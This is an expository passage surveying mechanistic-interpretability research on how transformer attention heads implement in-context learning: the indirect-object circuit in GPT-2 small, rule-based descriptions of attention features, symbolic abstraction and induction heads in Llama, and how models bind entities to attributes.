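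Both accounts may be right about what they measured. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with two variants, one grown in depth and one that reuses layers. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, but it hurt the token-loss score less. Removing induction heads also did more damage at later positions in the text, as expected if more text offers more to copy. Olsson and colleagues' claim therefore holds up better for their own measure than for few-shot learning, which is what most people mean by "in-context learning".

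### A circuit that picks the name that occurred once

The circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" shows how several heads can jointly carry out a rule. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced it in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The rule is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice and output the one that remains. They identified 26 heads in seven groups:

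| Heads | Active at | Attend to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | First "John" | Record that "John" came before "went" |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal the repetition and the position of the first "John" |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | Send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | Final "to" | Second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
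| Name mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Final "to" | Varies | Take over if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces only what one head sends to another chosen component. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names. To check that the name movers copy names in general, they also applied each one's output-value circuit directly to a name. The circuit put that name among its top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

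The induction heads here help pass on the position of the first "John", instead of making their usual kind of prediction, that "went" will follow the second "John". When Wang and colleagues altered the position information in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads, performance fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. Olsson and colleagues had found a related mechanism in GPT-2, in which one head retrieves the position of an earlier copy and an induction head attends to the next position.

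The S-inhibition heads send a signal that marks a position in the text and stays the same when another name fills that position. This makes the signal closer to a variable than a copied token is, but it does not represent the role of giver or receiver. The heads also send some information about the name itself, which has a smaller effect.

GPT-2 small gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John" in 99.3% of the test sentences, although the average probability of the right name was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80%, probably because any other word also counts as an error. Replacing every head outside the circuit with its average activity left the logit difference between the two names at 87% of the full model's.

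A circuit can score this high and still be incomplete. Removing all the name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues then removed the same sets of heads from the circuit and from the full model, which should affect both equally if the circuit contains everything relevant. The effects were roughly equal for random sets and for whole groups of heads. But for sets found through a targeted search, the logit differences of the circuit and the model were up to 3.09 apart, compared with a full logit difference of 3.56. They also didn't work out what the MLP layers do. The model could do the task without any one of them except the first, but it failed when they removed all the later ones together.

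Discarding duplicated names leaves no answer when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues created such passages by inserting a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part where John gives something away. The model then preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the problem. This is good evidence that the model relies on detecting duplicates. But it still preferred "Mary" in about three quarters of the passages where both names were repeated, so it must use other information as well.

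### Rules derived from the attention equations

Wang and colleagues started from one behaviour and looked for the heads behind it. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, started from the heads of GPT-2 small and tried to write down what each does as a list of rules. (A programmer can also compile rules into a transformer's weights, but then the rules are known from the start.)

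They used sparse autoencoders to split the vectors entering a head, and the head's output, into features. Whether an output feature $u$ becomes active then depends on two scores:

$$v_k = d_k^{\top} W_V^{\top} u, \qquad s_{q,k} = d_q^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_k$$

Here $d_k$ is the direction of an input feature at some earlier or current position, and $d_q$ is the direction of one at the current position. The value score $v_k$ says how strongly feature $k$ promotes the output feature if the head attends to it. The attention score $s_{q,k}$ says how strongly feature $q$ makes the head attend to feature $k$. Putting both into the attention equation gives

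$$\text{activation of } u = \max\!\Big(0,\; \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i} \sum_k f_k(x_i)\, v_k\Big), \qquad a_{t,i} \propto \exp\!\Big(\sum_{q,k} f_q(x_t)\, f_k(x_i)\, s_{q,k}\Big)$$

where $f_k(x_i)$ is the activation of feature $k$ at position $i$, $t$ is the current position, and $a_{t,i}$ is the attention weight from $t$ to $i$.

A skip-gram rule arises when the attention score and the value score are both high. Friedman and colleagues give the example "[Canadian city] … speaks → English", meaning that the head promotes "English" when the current word is "speaks" and a Canadian city appears earlier. An absence rule, such as "[Montreal] … speaks ↛ English", arises when another feature receives even more attention but has a negative value score.

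Absence rules arise because attention weights add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Vancouver" has an exponentiated score of 9 and the rest of the text adds up to 1, so it gets 90% of the attention. If "Montreal" then appears with an exponentiated score of 30, the share of "Vancouver" drops to 9/40, or 22.5%. The "English" feature would lose three quarters of its support even if the value of "Montreal" contributed nothing.

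A real first-layer feature works in much the same way. It is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" attends to an earlier "://". The word "twitter" attracts more attention than "://" (0.097 against 0.079), but its value score is close to zero (−0.007 against 0.119). So the feature is active for web addresses unless they contain "twitter", mostly because "twitter" draws the head's attention away from "://".

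Counting rules arise when promoting and suppressing features compete and the outcome depends on the number of each. A head can also count occurrences of a token when they compete for attention with the first token, whose score is fixed. Suppose the first token has an exponentiated score of 4 and each "games" has an exponentiated score of 1. One, two and three occurrences of "games" then get 20%, 33% and 43% of the attention, so a feature with a threshold of 40% becomes active only at the third. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature that tended to be more active when "games" occurred several times, but they report only a few examples of counting.

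To extract skip-gram rules automatically, they took the 100 input features with the highest value scores for each output feature and paired each with the 100 features that attended to it most. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs, either by the size of the scores or by their measured influence on a small sample of text, and predicted that the output feature would be active whenever any of the top pairs was present. They tested this on 100 random features per head. For most features, about 100 skip-gram rules described the behaviour well. Some features needed far fewer, and a single rule, "If … then", explained most of the behaviour of one first-layer feature. In higher layers, the rules fit less well and more were needed, perhaps partly because the autoencoder's features are a poor basis for rules there.

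Absence rules are common. The paper's abstract reports them in over a fourth of first-layer features, while its introduction reports them in over a third, and they become more frequent in higher layers. These figures are rough estimates because Friedman and colleagues checked only the strongest pair for each feature. They also tested the effect directly in the first layer by putting one to four copies of the distracting word in front of a text. The output feature became weaker with each copy. Any extra word takes some attention, so part of this drop may not depend on which word was added.

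Skip-gram rules probably fit well partly because of how they were tested. Half of the test texts were those that activated a feature most strongly, and the other half were random texts that did not activate it. The test therefore included few texts like "http://twitter.com", which show where a skip-gram rule is wrong because they match the rule but don't activate the feature. The test also ignored how active a feature was.

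Attention in one small model from 2019 can thus be written, at least approximately, as if-then rules. Unlike the rules in an ordinary program, these all apply at once, to varying degrees, and adding a word to the text can weaken a rule whose condition still holds. A list of 100 alternatives is also a long description for one feature, and the autoencoder learned 2,048 features for each head. The rules describe when an output feature becomes active, but not what the feature means or what the MLP layers and later heads do with it.

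Skip-gram rules also lack variables. Each rule specifies both of its features and can't simply require that they match. Expressing an induction head's single rule, "A B … A → B", would require a separate skip-gram rule for every token that could replace A.

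## Attention heads that apply rules to variables

Skip-gram rules have no variables, but *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) argues that large models do learn rules with variables. The paper proposes that three kinds of attention heads, working in sequence, solve ABA and ABB problems.

The main experiments use Llama-3.1 70B, which has 80 layers of 64 heads. Each prompt contains two complete examples of one rule and an unfinished third. The items are random tokens from the model's vocabulary, and no token appears as an item in more than one example. The model completes the third example correctly 95% of the time. An ordinary induction head would help little, because the current token is a separator that several different tokens have followed earlier in the prompt, and in an ABA problem none of those tokens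 is the right answer.

### One problem, step by step

In one of their illustrations, the complete examples are "iac ^ ilege ^ iac" and "ptest ^ yi ^ ptest", and the unfinished one is "ks ^ ixe ^". The right continuation is "ks". On the proposed account, the model finds it as follows:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the items within each complete example. At the second "iac", the query matches the key of the first "iac", so the head attends there. It brings back the position of the match (first in the example) and leaves the token's identity behind. The same happens at the second "ptest", so both positions now carry the same mark, A.
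2. In intermediate layers, symbolic induction heads work at the final separator, where the model has to predict a third item. They attend to the third items of the complete examples and write the mark they find there, A, into the residual stream.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads use this A as their query. It matches the first item of the unfinished example, and the heads copy the token there, "ks".

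With ABB examples, each third item would match the second, the mark would be B, and the retrieval heads would copy "ixe". Programmers call the last step indirection, meaning that the variable specifies where to find the answer and a separate lookup fetches it.

The first step needs a head whose output depends on which tokens match but not on what they are. Altabaa and colleagues had built this property into the Abstractor, a variant of the transformer, through an operation called relational cross-attention. It differs from ordinary attention only in the values:

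$$\text{ordinary: } o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,W_V x_j \qquad\qquad \text{relational: } o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,s_j$$

Here $o_i$ is the head's output at position $i$, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and $x_j$ is the residual stream at $j$. The vector $s_j$ is learned separately and contains no information about the token at $j$. Suppose $s_1$ marks the first item and $s_2$ the second, and the third item attends to them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The head's output at the third item is then $0.9\,s_1+0.1\,s_2$, whether the line is "iac ilege iac" or "dog cat dog". An ordinary head can do the same if its value matrix discards the token's identity and keeps its position. Yang and colleagues propose that Llama learned heads of this kind.

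### Prompts that separate a role from a word

In an ordinary ABA prompt, the role "first item" and the word that fills it always occur together, so activity that represents one is hard to tell from activity that represents the other. Yang and colleagues separated them with pairs of prompts:

| Prompt | Complete examples | Unfinished example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ABA | iac ilege iac; ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
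| Same answer, other rule (ABB) | ilege iac iac; yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
| Same rule, other answer (ABA) | iac ilege iac; ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ixe |

The first two prompts have the same right answer, "ks", and their complete examples end in the same tokens. Copying a representation of the word "ks" from the second prompt into the first should therefore change nothing, but copying a representation of the role B should make the model choose the first prompt's second item, "ixe". This is a demanding test because "ixe" is the wrong answer to both prompts. The third prompt helps identify heads that carry the word itself. Copying their activity from the third prompt into the first should also favour "ixe", because those heads carry the word "ixe" in the third prompt.

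Yang and colleagues scored each patch by how far it moved the model towards the expected answer:

$$s=(\ell'_{\text{ixe}}-\ell'_{\text{ks}})-(\ell_{\text{ixe}}-\ell_{\text{ks}})$$

Here $\ell$ is a logit before the patch and $\ell'$ is the same logit after it. If the logits of "ks" and "ixe" change from 12 and 9 to 11 and 10, the score is $(-1)-(-3)=2$. The patch has raised the odds of "ixe" against "ks" about sevenfold, but the model would still answer "ks". A clearly positive score therefore shows an influence in the predicted direction, but that influence may be too small to change the answer.

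### What the tests found in Llama

Patching whole layers produced effects where the account predicts them. Changing the rule had an effect in early layers at the third item of each example, and again in intermediate layers at the final position. Changing the word had an effect in later layers at the final position. Only a small share of the model's 5,120 heads scored significantly above zero after a correction for the number of heads tested. The highest single-head scores were about 0.5 for symbol abstraction heads, 1 for symbolic induction heads and 1.2 for retrieval heads, so no head determines the answer alone.

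The attention patterns also fit the heads' proposed roles. At the third item, symbol abstraction heads attended to the first item in ABA examples and to the second in ABB examples. This pattern was sharper in the second example than in the first. At the final position, symbolic induction heads attended to the earlier third items, and retrieval heads attended to the word the model was about to write.

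To find out what the heads represent, Yang and colleagues measured how similar a head's activity was across prompts that shared a role, a word, both or neither. They then correlated the results with two idealised patterns. In one, activity is similar whenever the role is the same; in the other, whenever the token is the same. Each cell gives the correlation with the role pattern first and with the token pattern second:

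| Heads | Queries | Keys | Values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.30 / 0.41 | 0.62 / 0.22 | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.56 / 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | see below | see below | 0.69 / 0.19 | 0.69 / 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.57 / 0.06 | 0.50 / 0.23 | 0.07 / 0.55 | 0.11 / 0.35 |

The retrieval heads match the account best, since their queries follow roles and their values follow tokens. The symbol abstraction heads match it less well. If they compare tokens, their keys should mainly represent tokens, but the keys resembled the role pattern more than the token pattern.

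Symbolic induction heads might match on the preceding variable, as ordinary induction heads match on the preceding token, or they might simply match on position within the example. The rules ABA and ABB can't distinguish these hypotheses, so a separate test of the heads' queries and keys used longer rules (AABA, ABCB and ABCC). The preceding-variable hypothesis correlated with the queries at 0.33 and with the keys at 0.29, while the position hypothesis correlated at 0.63 and 0.73. The heads therefore seem to look up what appeared at the same position in the previous example, which differs from how ordinary induction heads work.

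The outputs of the first two kinds of heads still contained some information about particular tokens. But a linear probe trained on these outputs could classify the third item as an A or a B with more than 98% accuracy, even when the test prompts shared no tokens with the training prompts. Some directions in the output therefore represent the role in the same way for different words. The role pattern was weaker when the model answered wrongly. The correlation fell from 0.63 on correct trials to 0.49 on errors for symbolic induction heads, and from 0.52 to 0.47 for symbol abstraction heads.

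In the ablation test, Yang and colleagues removed heads of one type in order of their scores. For each type, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed random or low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all heads in the model to get the same result.

This is much better evidence for a variable than Quirke found for arithmetic operations, where copying a head's activity did not transfer the operation. The difference may arise because Quirke's prompts asked for an operation explicitly, whereas Llama had to infer the rule from examples. Quirke's one success in a full-sized model also involved prompts that left the task open and a direction derived from examples.

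The ablations compared the selected heads with other heads only on the ABA task, so they don't show whether the model needs the selected heads for the ABA rule specifically or for reading any list of examples. Every item was also a single token, so the first item of the unfinished example always stood three tokens before the end and the second item one token before it. The mark A could therefore mean "three tokens back" rather than "first item", and distinguishing the two would require items of varying length.

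### Other models and harder analogies

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching in 12 more models from the GPT-2, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. With ten examples, every model outside the GPT-2 family was almost perfect on the task and had all three kinds of heads, in the expected order of layers. The four GPT-2 models did poorly. They had few or no symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB, but they had significant scores for the other two kinds of heads. A head can therefore meet the test for a symbolic induction head in a model with hardly any sign of the stage that is supposed to supply its variables.

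They also tested Llama-3.1 70B on two other kinds of problems. In letter-string analogies, a successor rule turns "i j k" into "i j l", and a predecessor rule turns "j k l" into "i k l". The model solved 99.2% of the successor problems and 82.0% of the predecessor problems. In verbal analogies, the model had to continue with a synonym or an antonym. It preferred the correct word over the one the other relation would give in 77.0% of synonym problems and 88.4% of antonym problems. Using patching, they again found three groups of heads in roughly the same order.

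These problems require more than copying. For the letter strings, patching MLP layers had an effect mostly when those layers came after the retrieval heads. This suggests that the heads fetch a letter and MLP layers then turn it into the next or previous one.

The heads in each of the three groups varied from task to task. Scores for symbolic induction heads correlated at 0.54 between ABA and ABB, and at 0.57 between successor and predecessor problems. The correlation was −0.63 between synonyms and antonyms, so heads that mattered more for one relation tended to matter less for the other. Scores for symbol abstraction heads correlated at 0.20 or less across tasks. The results look more like a common sequence of steps that different heads carry out for different relations than like one general mechanism for handling variables, which we would expect to use the same heads each time.

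### Training a network until the rule appears

A study of finished models can't show why these mechanisms formed. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on a shorter version of the task, with one complete example and then two tokens to continue. Their standard network had the same layout as GPT-2 small. Taylor Webb also co-wrote the Llama study and the Abstractor paper, so this is not an independent replication.

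The trained transformer developed symbol abstraction heads, and patching located three of them in the first layer. These heads attended from the third token to the matching earlier one, and their outputs were similar for prompts with the same rule, even when the tokens differed. This means the size of the original GPT-2 small can't explain why it has hardly any such heads. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) also reports that a model with only two layers can learn abstract templates from sequences built on them.

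Li and Webb did not find symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Their network seems to apply the rule by a rotation at the final position. Early layers store the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate subspaces, one for each role, and the output depends on only one subspace. Later layers either leave the subspaces as they are or rotate them, depending on the rule. In a simplified picture with a single direction for each role, the output layer receives

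$$b\cos\theta + a\sin\theta$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the contributions of the first and second token. For ABB the angle $\theta$ is 0° and the output is $b$. For ABA it is 90° and the output is $a$.

Li and Webb saw an arc of this kind when they plotted the residual stream layer by layer. They also trained probes on prompts with one rule to detect whether a token was the right answer, then tested them on prompts with the other rule. In the first five layers, the probes picked the wrong token every time because they had learned to detect the token's role instead. In the last five, they were always right. This shows that the information changes from role to answer in the layers between. The evidence that a rotation causes this change is weaker, because Li and Webb did not intervene on the rotation itself.

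### Varied data and the flip rate

To compare many networks, Li and Webb measured whether swapping the role representation changed the answer. They averaged the residual stream at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts to get a vector $\hat e_A$, and over 1,000 ABB prompts to get $\hat e_B$. In a new ABA prompt, they then replaced the vector $z$ at that position, in every layer at once, with

$$z-\hat e_A+\hat e_B$$

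and did the reverse in ABB prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gives exactly the answer that the other rule requires. Unlike a shift in logits, this counts only changed answers.

| Varied condition | Least diverse | Flip rate | Most diverse | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct training prompts (vocabulary of 10,000) | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
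| Vocabulary (two rules) | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | near 100% |
| Number of rules (vocabulary of 100) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens that appear in only one role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |

The networks in the first row, trained on 200 prompts, memorised them and failed on new ones, so they had no general solution for the intervention to reveal. Networks trained on two rules with a vocabulary of 100 solved new prompts even though their flip rate was only 5%, so they must have generalised in some other way. Training on ten rules, such as ABABA and ABCBA, made that alternative much less common.

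In the last row, Li and Webb let some tokens appear only as A and others only as B during training. When this holds for all tokens (full bias), a network can solve the task without comparing tokens, because the third token's identity reveals the rule and the identities of the two final tokens reveal which one to output. At every level of bias, the networks scored close to 100% on prompts that respected these roles. With a vocabulary of 100 and full bias, they failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time, so that former A tokens appeared only as B. According to the paper's appendix, the flip rates in the bias experiments also come from reversed prompts, so the drop to near 0% partly reflects the same failure. With a large vocabulary, networks handled the reversed prompts well even after fully biased training, presumably because training is less likely to produce a shortcut that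 has to be learned token by token when there are thousands of tokens.

These flip rates were measured when a network first reached 95% accuracy. With vocabularies of 50 and 100, the flip rate rose sharply after much more training. This delay resembles grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. A much smaller network, with two layers and about half a million parameters, showed no such delay at a vocabulary of 50. Its flip rate was 96% when it first became accurate, compared with 0% for the standard 12-layer network. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution and had to learn the rule directly.

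### Networks without attention

Relational cross-attention suggests that attention is particularly suited to such rules, because a query-key match tests for sameness. Li and Webb removed the relevant architectural features one at a time, using a vocabulary of 10,000. The flip rate stayed at 100% when they gave each position its own MLP parameters, and also when they used the same matrix for queries, keys and values. It fell to about 90%, and varied more between runs, when they replaced the dot product with a small learned network.

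They then removed attention altogether. The new network joined the vectors of all tokens into one long vector and passed it through four blocks of MLP layers, so every block had access to the whole sequence. It reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs and responded to biased data and small vocabularies much as the transformer did. It took about 40,000 training steps to become accurate, compared with 20,000 for the transformer, so attention made learning faster here but wasn't necessary.

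The intervention is less specific in this network, which has no separate vector for the third token. Li and Webb instead added the difference between the two averages to the network's entire state in every block. A flip shows that the state contains a direction for the rule that works across different tokens. Li and Webb don't establish how the network computes that direction or uses it to select a token. The inputs were also only a few tokens long, so the result provides little evidence about texts in which related words may be thousands of tokens apart.

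A second task gave similar results. Each prompt names two entities with one attribute each and then repeats one of the entities, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". Earlier research had suggested that models solve such problems with binding IDs, abstract tags that an entity shares with its attribute. Li and Webb averaged the activity at the final token over prompts that asked about the first pair, did the same for the second pair, and swapped the two averages. They estimated the averages on half of the entities and tested them on the other half.

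The swap produced the other entity's attribute in 100% of cases, both in a transformer and in a network without attention. The rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100% with every larger vocabulary. When every token served only as an entity or only as an attribute during training, the rate fell to 44%, a smaller drop than in the ABA task. The smaller drop is plausible because this bias isn't a complete shortcut: even if "Bob" is always an entity, that isn't enough to determine which attribute is Bob's.

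### Roles, rules and function vectors

The averages that Li and Webb swapped closely resemble function vectors, which Todd and colleagues described in 2023. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, produced by attention heads called function-vector heads. To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task. They then replace a single head's output at the final position with its average output on intact prompts and measure how much of the right answer's probability this restores.

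Yang and colleagues calculated this score for every head in Llama-3.1 70B. Its correlation was 0.86 with their score for symbolic induction heads but only 0.11 with the usual measure of induction heads. They concluded that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) also treats them as the same heads under two names. When Yang and colleagues instead measured function vectors at the third item of each example, the score correlated with that for symbol abstraction heads at 0.47 but with that for symbolic induction heads at only 0.06. The model seems to form a code within each example first and then combine the codes at the end of the prompt.

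The correlation of 0.86 is partly expected, because both scores measure how much a head's output at the final position affects the choice between ABA and ABB. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the heads that produce function vectors for other tasks, such as naming a country's capital, also handle A and B.

If the heads are the same, the signal they pass on could be a variable, as Yang and colleagues describe it, holding the predicted next item in a sequence of As and Bs. It could equally be a label for the task, such as "this is the ABA task". Tests with ABA and ABB can't distinguish the two, because the third item is A exactly when the rule is ABA, so a single yes-or-no signal would fit either description. The best reason to call it a variable is that retrieval heads then use it to choose a position in the unfinished example and copy whatever token is there. Either way, the heads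 are linked to ordinary induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, by Yin and Steinhardt, found that function-vector heads often develop out of induction heads during training.

### Whether "symbolic" is the right word

If a symbol only has to represent a role in the same way whatever fills it, and affect the answer, then Llama has one for this task. The probe worked on new tokens, and the patches pushed the model towards an answer that was wrong for both prompts, neither of which would happen if the model had only memorised links between particular tokens.

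Symbolic systems in Fodor and Pylyshyn's older sense also combine the same symbols into new structures, so a variable that works in ABA should also work in a rule the system was not trained on. None of these experiments tests that. Li and Webb's networks were trained on every rule and only had to recognise which one applied. Even in the networks with ten rules, the intervention swapped only the endings of ABABA and ABABB. A better test would be to insert the representation of A from one rule into a prompt with an unfamiliar rule and check whether the model still treats it as the first item.

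The traces of token identity in the heads' outputs are a smaller problem. They would do no harm if later heads used only the directions that mark roles, but the probe did not test this. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues thought the model was more likely to implement the three stages approximately than exactly. The later version leaves the question open. They add that human reasoning, which the content of a problem can also disturb, may be approximate in a similar way.

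Li and Webb conclude that symbolic mechanisms develop mainly because of varied data, rather than architecture. Their results support this for the flip rate on small tasks, but the mechanisms themselves may differ between networks. Llama seems to use three stages of heads, while their transformer uses one such stage and apparently a rotation. How the network without attention works is unknown. In Marr's terms, these networks may agree at the computational level and differ at the algorithmic level. A high flip rate therefore shows that a network has a general code for the rule, but not that it processes symbols in any particular way.

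Li and Webb's networks with a vocabulary of 100 solved new ABA problems before they had a usable role representation, so Yang and colleagues go too far when they suggest that neural networks can acquire abstract reasoning only by developing their own symbol processing. The evidence fits the weaker claim that role representations become more likely as the data make shortcuts harder to learn, and that they help when familiar tokens appear in unfamiliar roles.

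The last of the three stages also requires the model to have already linked A to "ks", for example by adding a mark for A to the residual stream at the position of "ks". Without this link, a retrieval head cannot turn A into "ks". Yang and colleagues took this idea from research on binding IDs and assumed it without testing it.

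## How models link entities to their attributes in context

Suppose a prompt begins "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome." To identify where Bob lives, a model has to represent which city belongs to which person. Researchers call this binding. Representing the four names is not enough, because "Alice lives in Rome. Bob lives in Paris" contains the same four. Retrieval heads need such a link to turn "first item" into a particular word.

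### Tags shared by an entity and its attribute

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model marks both members of a pair with the same abstract tag, or binding ID. Their main experiments used a version of LLaMA with about 30 billion parameters. A typical prompt says that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in that of Thailand, then asks which city one of them lives in. On their account, the vectors at the two members of pair number $k$ are sums:

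$$\text{entity: } f_E(e)+b_E(k) \qquad\qquad \text{attribute: } f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

Here $f_E(e)$ and $f_A(a)$ represent the content ("Alice", "France"), and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ represent the tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model searches for the country whose tag corresponds to Bob's.

A model could instead store the name "Alice" in the vector at "France". To distinguish the two accounts, Feng and Steinhardt copied vectors between prompts. Suppose a second prompt starts with Carol, who lives in the capital of Peru. They would replace the residual stream at "France" with the one at "Peru" in every layer and leave all other positions unchanged. If the copied vector contained "Carol", the model would find no match for Alice when asked about her, but if it contained the tag for the first pair, the model should place Alice in Lima. The model answered as the tag account predicts. When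 Feng and Steinhardt replaced both the person and the country, the model gave the new answer for the new person and was roughly undecided about the old one.

Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether the model pairs words by their location in the text. LLaMA encodes position by rotating each query and key in its attention heads by an angle that depends on position, rather than by adding position information to the residual stream. A researcher can therefore change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector itself. When Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the two people's apparent positions until they had swapped, the answers hardly changed. Swapping the countries had a small effect, apparently because the model slightly favours later countries whoever the question is about. Tags may still depend on order, since a tag could record that France was the first country in the text,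 and moving the vector afterwards would leave that record intact.

A more direct test changed the tags alone. Averaging over 500 samples gave the difference between the vectors of second and first countries, in which the contents of particular countries should cancel out. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should exchange their tags. The table gives accuracy according to the original text, after a correction for the preference for later countries:

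| Intervention | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Shift the countries in random directions | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Exchanging both sets of tags restores the original pairs, as it should if only the match between tags matters. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA also used exchanged tags in a longer inference, from a person to a country, then to its capital, and then to the colour that the person living there likes. Exchanging the tags reduced accuracy, measured against the original text, from 0.73–0.79 to 0.24–0.28.

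Tags also transfer between tasks. In a version with three pairs, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33, Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags and inserted others. Accuracy was 0.88 with tags taken from the same task, 0.80 with tags from sentences about the food people like, 0.71 with tags from coloured shapes, and 0.31 with random vectors. So the tags are abstract and don't seem to encode much about which relation holds, since a tag from "likes eating" also works for "lives in". Mixtures of tags also worked if the tags of the two pairs were far enough apart, but accuracy fell to chance as they came closer together.

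The tags had more reliable effects in larger LLaMA and Pythia models, but models also use other methods. In a multiple-choice task that listed lines such as "A: Negative" before the question, the 13-billion-parameter model Tulu seemed to store each letter directly with its option. Copying the vectors at the last token of "Negative" and the following space from one prompt to the other was almost enough to change which letter went with which option, although those tokens were identical in both prompts.

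### Longer lists and three ways to retrieve an answer

Two or three pairs are an easy case. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups, each with two or three items, and found that models combine three mechanisms:

- The positional mechanism looks for the group's place in the list, such as "second group".
- The lexical mechanism looks for the group that contains the word in the question, such as "Ann".
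- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself, such as "the word 'pie' in this text".

The model needs the reflexive mechanism because of the causal mask. Suppose a text contains "Ann loves pie" and the question is "Who loves pie?" The vector at "Ann" can't contain "pie", which comes later, so a search for "pie" can't find "Ann" directly. But the vector at "pie" can contain a reference back to "Ann". When "pie" appears again in the question, its position picks up this reference and passes it to the end of the prompt, where the model uses it to find "Ann".

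In ordinary prompts, all three mechanisms lead to the same word. To make them disagree, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched activity between pairs of prompts like these:

| Group | Original prompt | Source of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

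They copied the residual stream at the last position from the source prompt into the original prompt, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. If the copied vector means "second group", the model should answer "jam". If it means "the group with Ann", the model should answer "ale", which is what Ann loves in the original prompt. If it points to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer should remain "tea".

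"Pie" is also the correct answer to the source prompt, so the patch might have copied a finished answer. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the test with a source answer, such as "cod", that did not appear in the original prompt. A finished answer would have made the model write "cod", but it did not. The same patch one layer later did produce "cod". The earlier vector therefore contained a pointer that only works if the word is in the prompt.

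The study covered nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It tested all nine on two of the tasks and two of the models on all ten. With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone at the start and end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many other answers there came from groups near the one the patch indicated, so the models still had information about position, but it was imprecise. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence in the middle. In groups of three items, the reflexive mechanism mattered most when the question asked for the first item, and the lexical mechanism when it asked for the last.

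Lists with more groups also make longer texts, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists with filler until they were as long as the list of 20 groups. The blurring still depended mainly on the number of groups. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism became weaker and the positional one noisier, which may contribute to the loss of information from the middle of long texts.

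They summarised the results in a formula for the score of each group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\!\big(i \mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

The three mechanisms point to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. The formula's first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so it also gives some weight to neighbouring groups. Its width $\sigma$ depends on the position in the list. The other two terms give weight to only one group each. On a scale where 1 means the predicted probabilities are identical to the model's, the formula scored 0.95 on average for the smallest Gemma model. An exact positional mechanism alone scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 scored by assigning every group the same probability.

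The 0.95 describes averages over many patched runs, so the formula may predict individual answers less well. The patches also create a conflict between the mechanisms that normal text doesn't contain. When the researchers made the positional mechanism agree with one of the others, the model consistently chose the group they both pointed to. The study therefore revises Feng and Steinhardt's account without contradicting their results. With two pairs, a tag for the pair's place in the list is enough, and the other mechanisms are needed only when there are many similar tags to tell apart.

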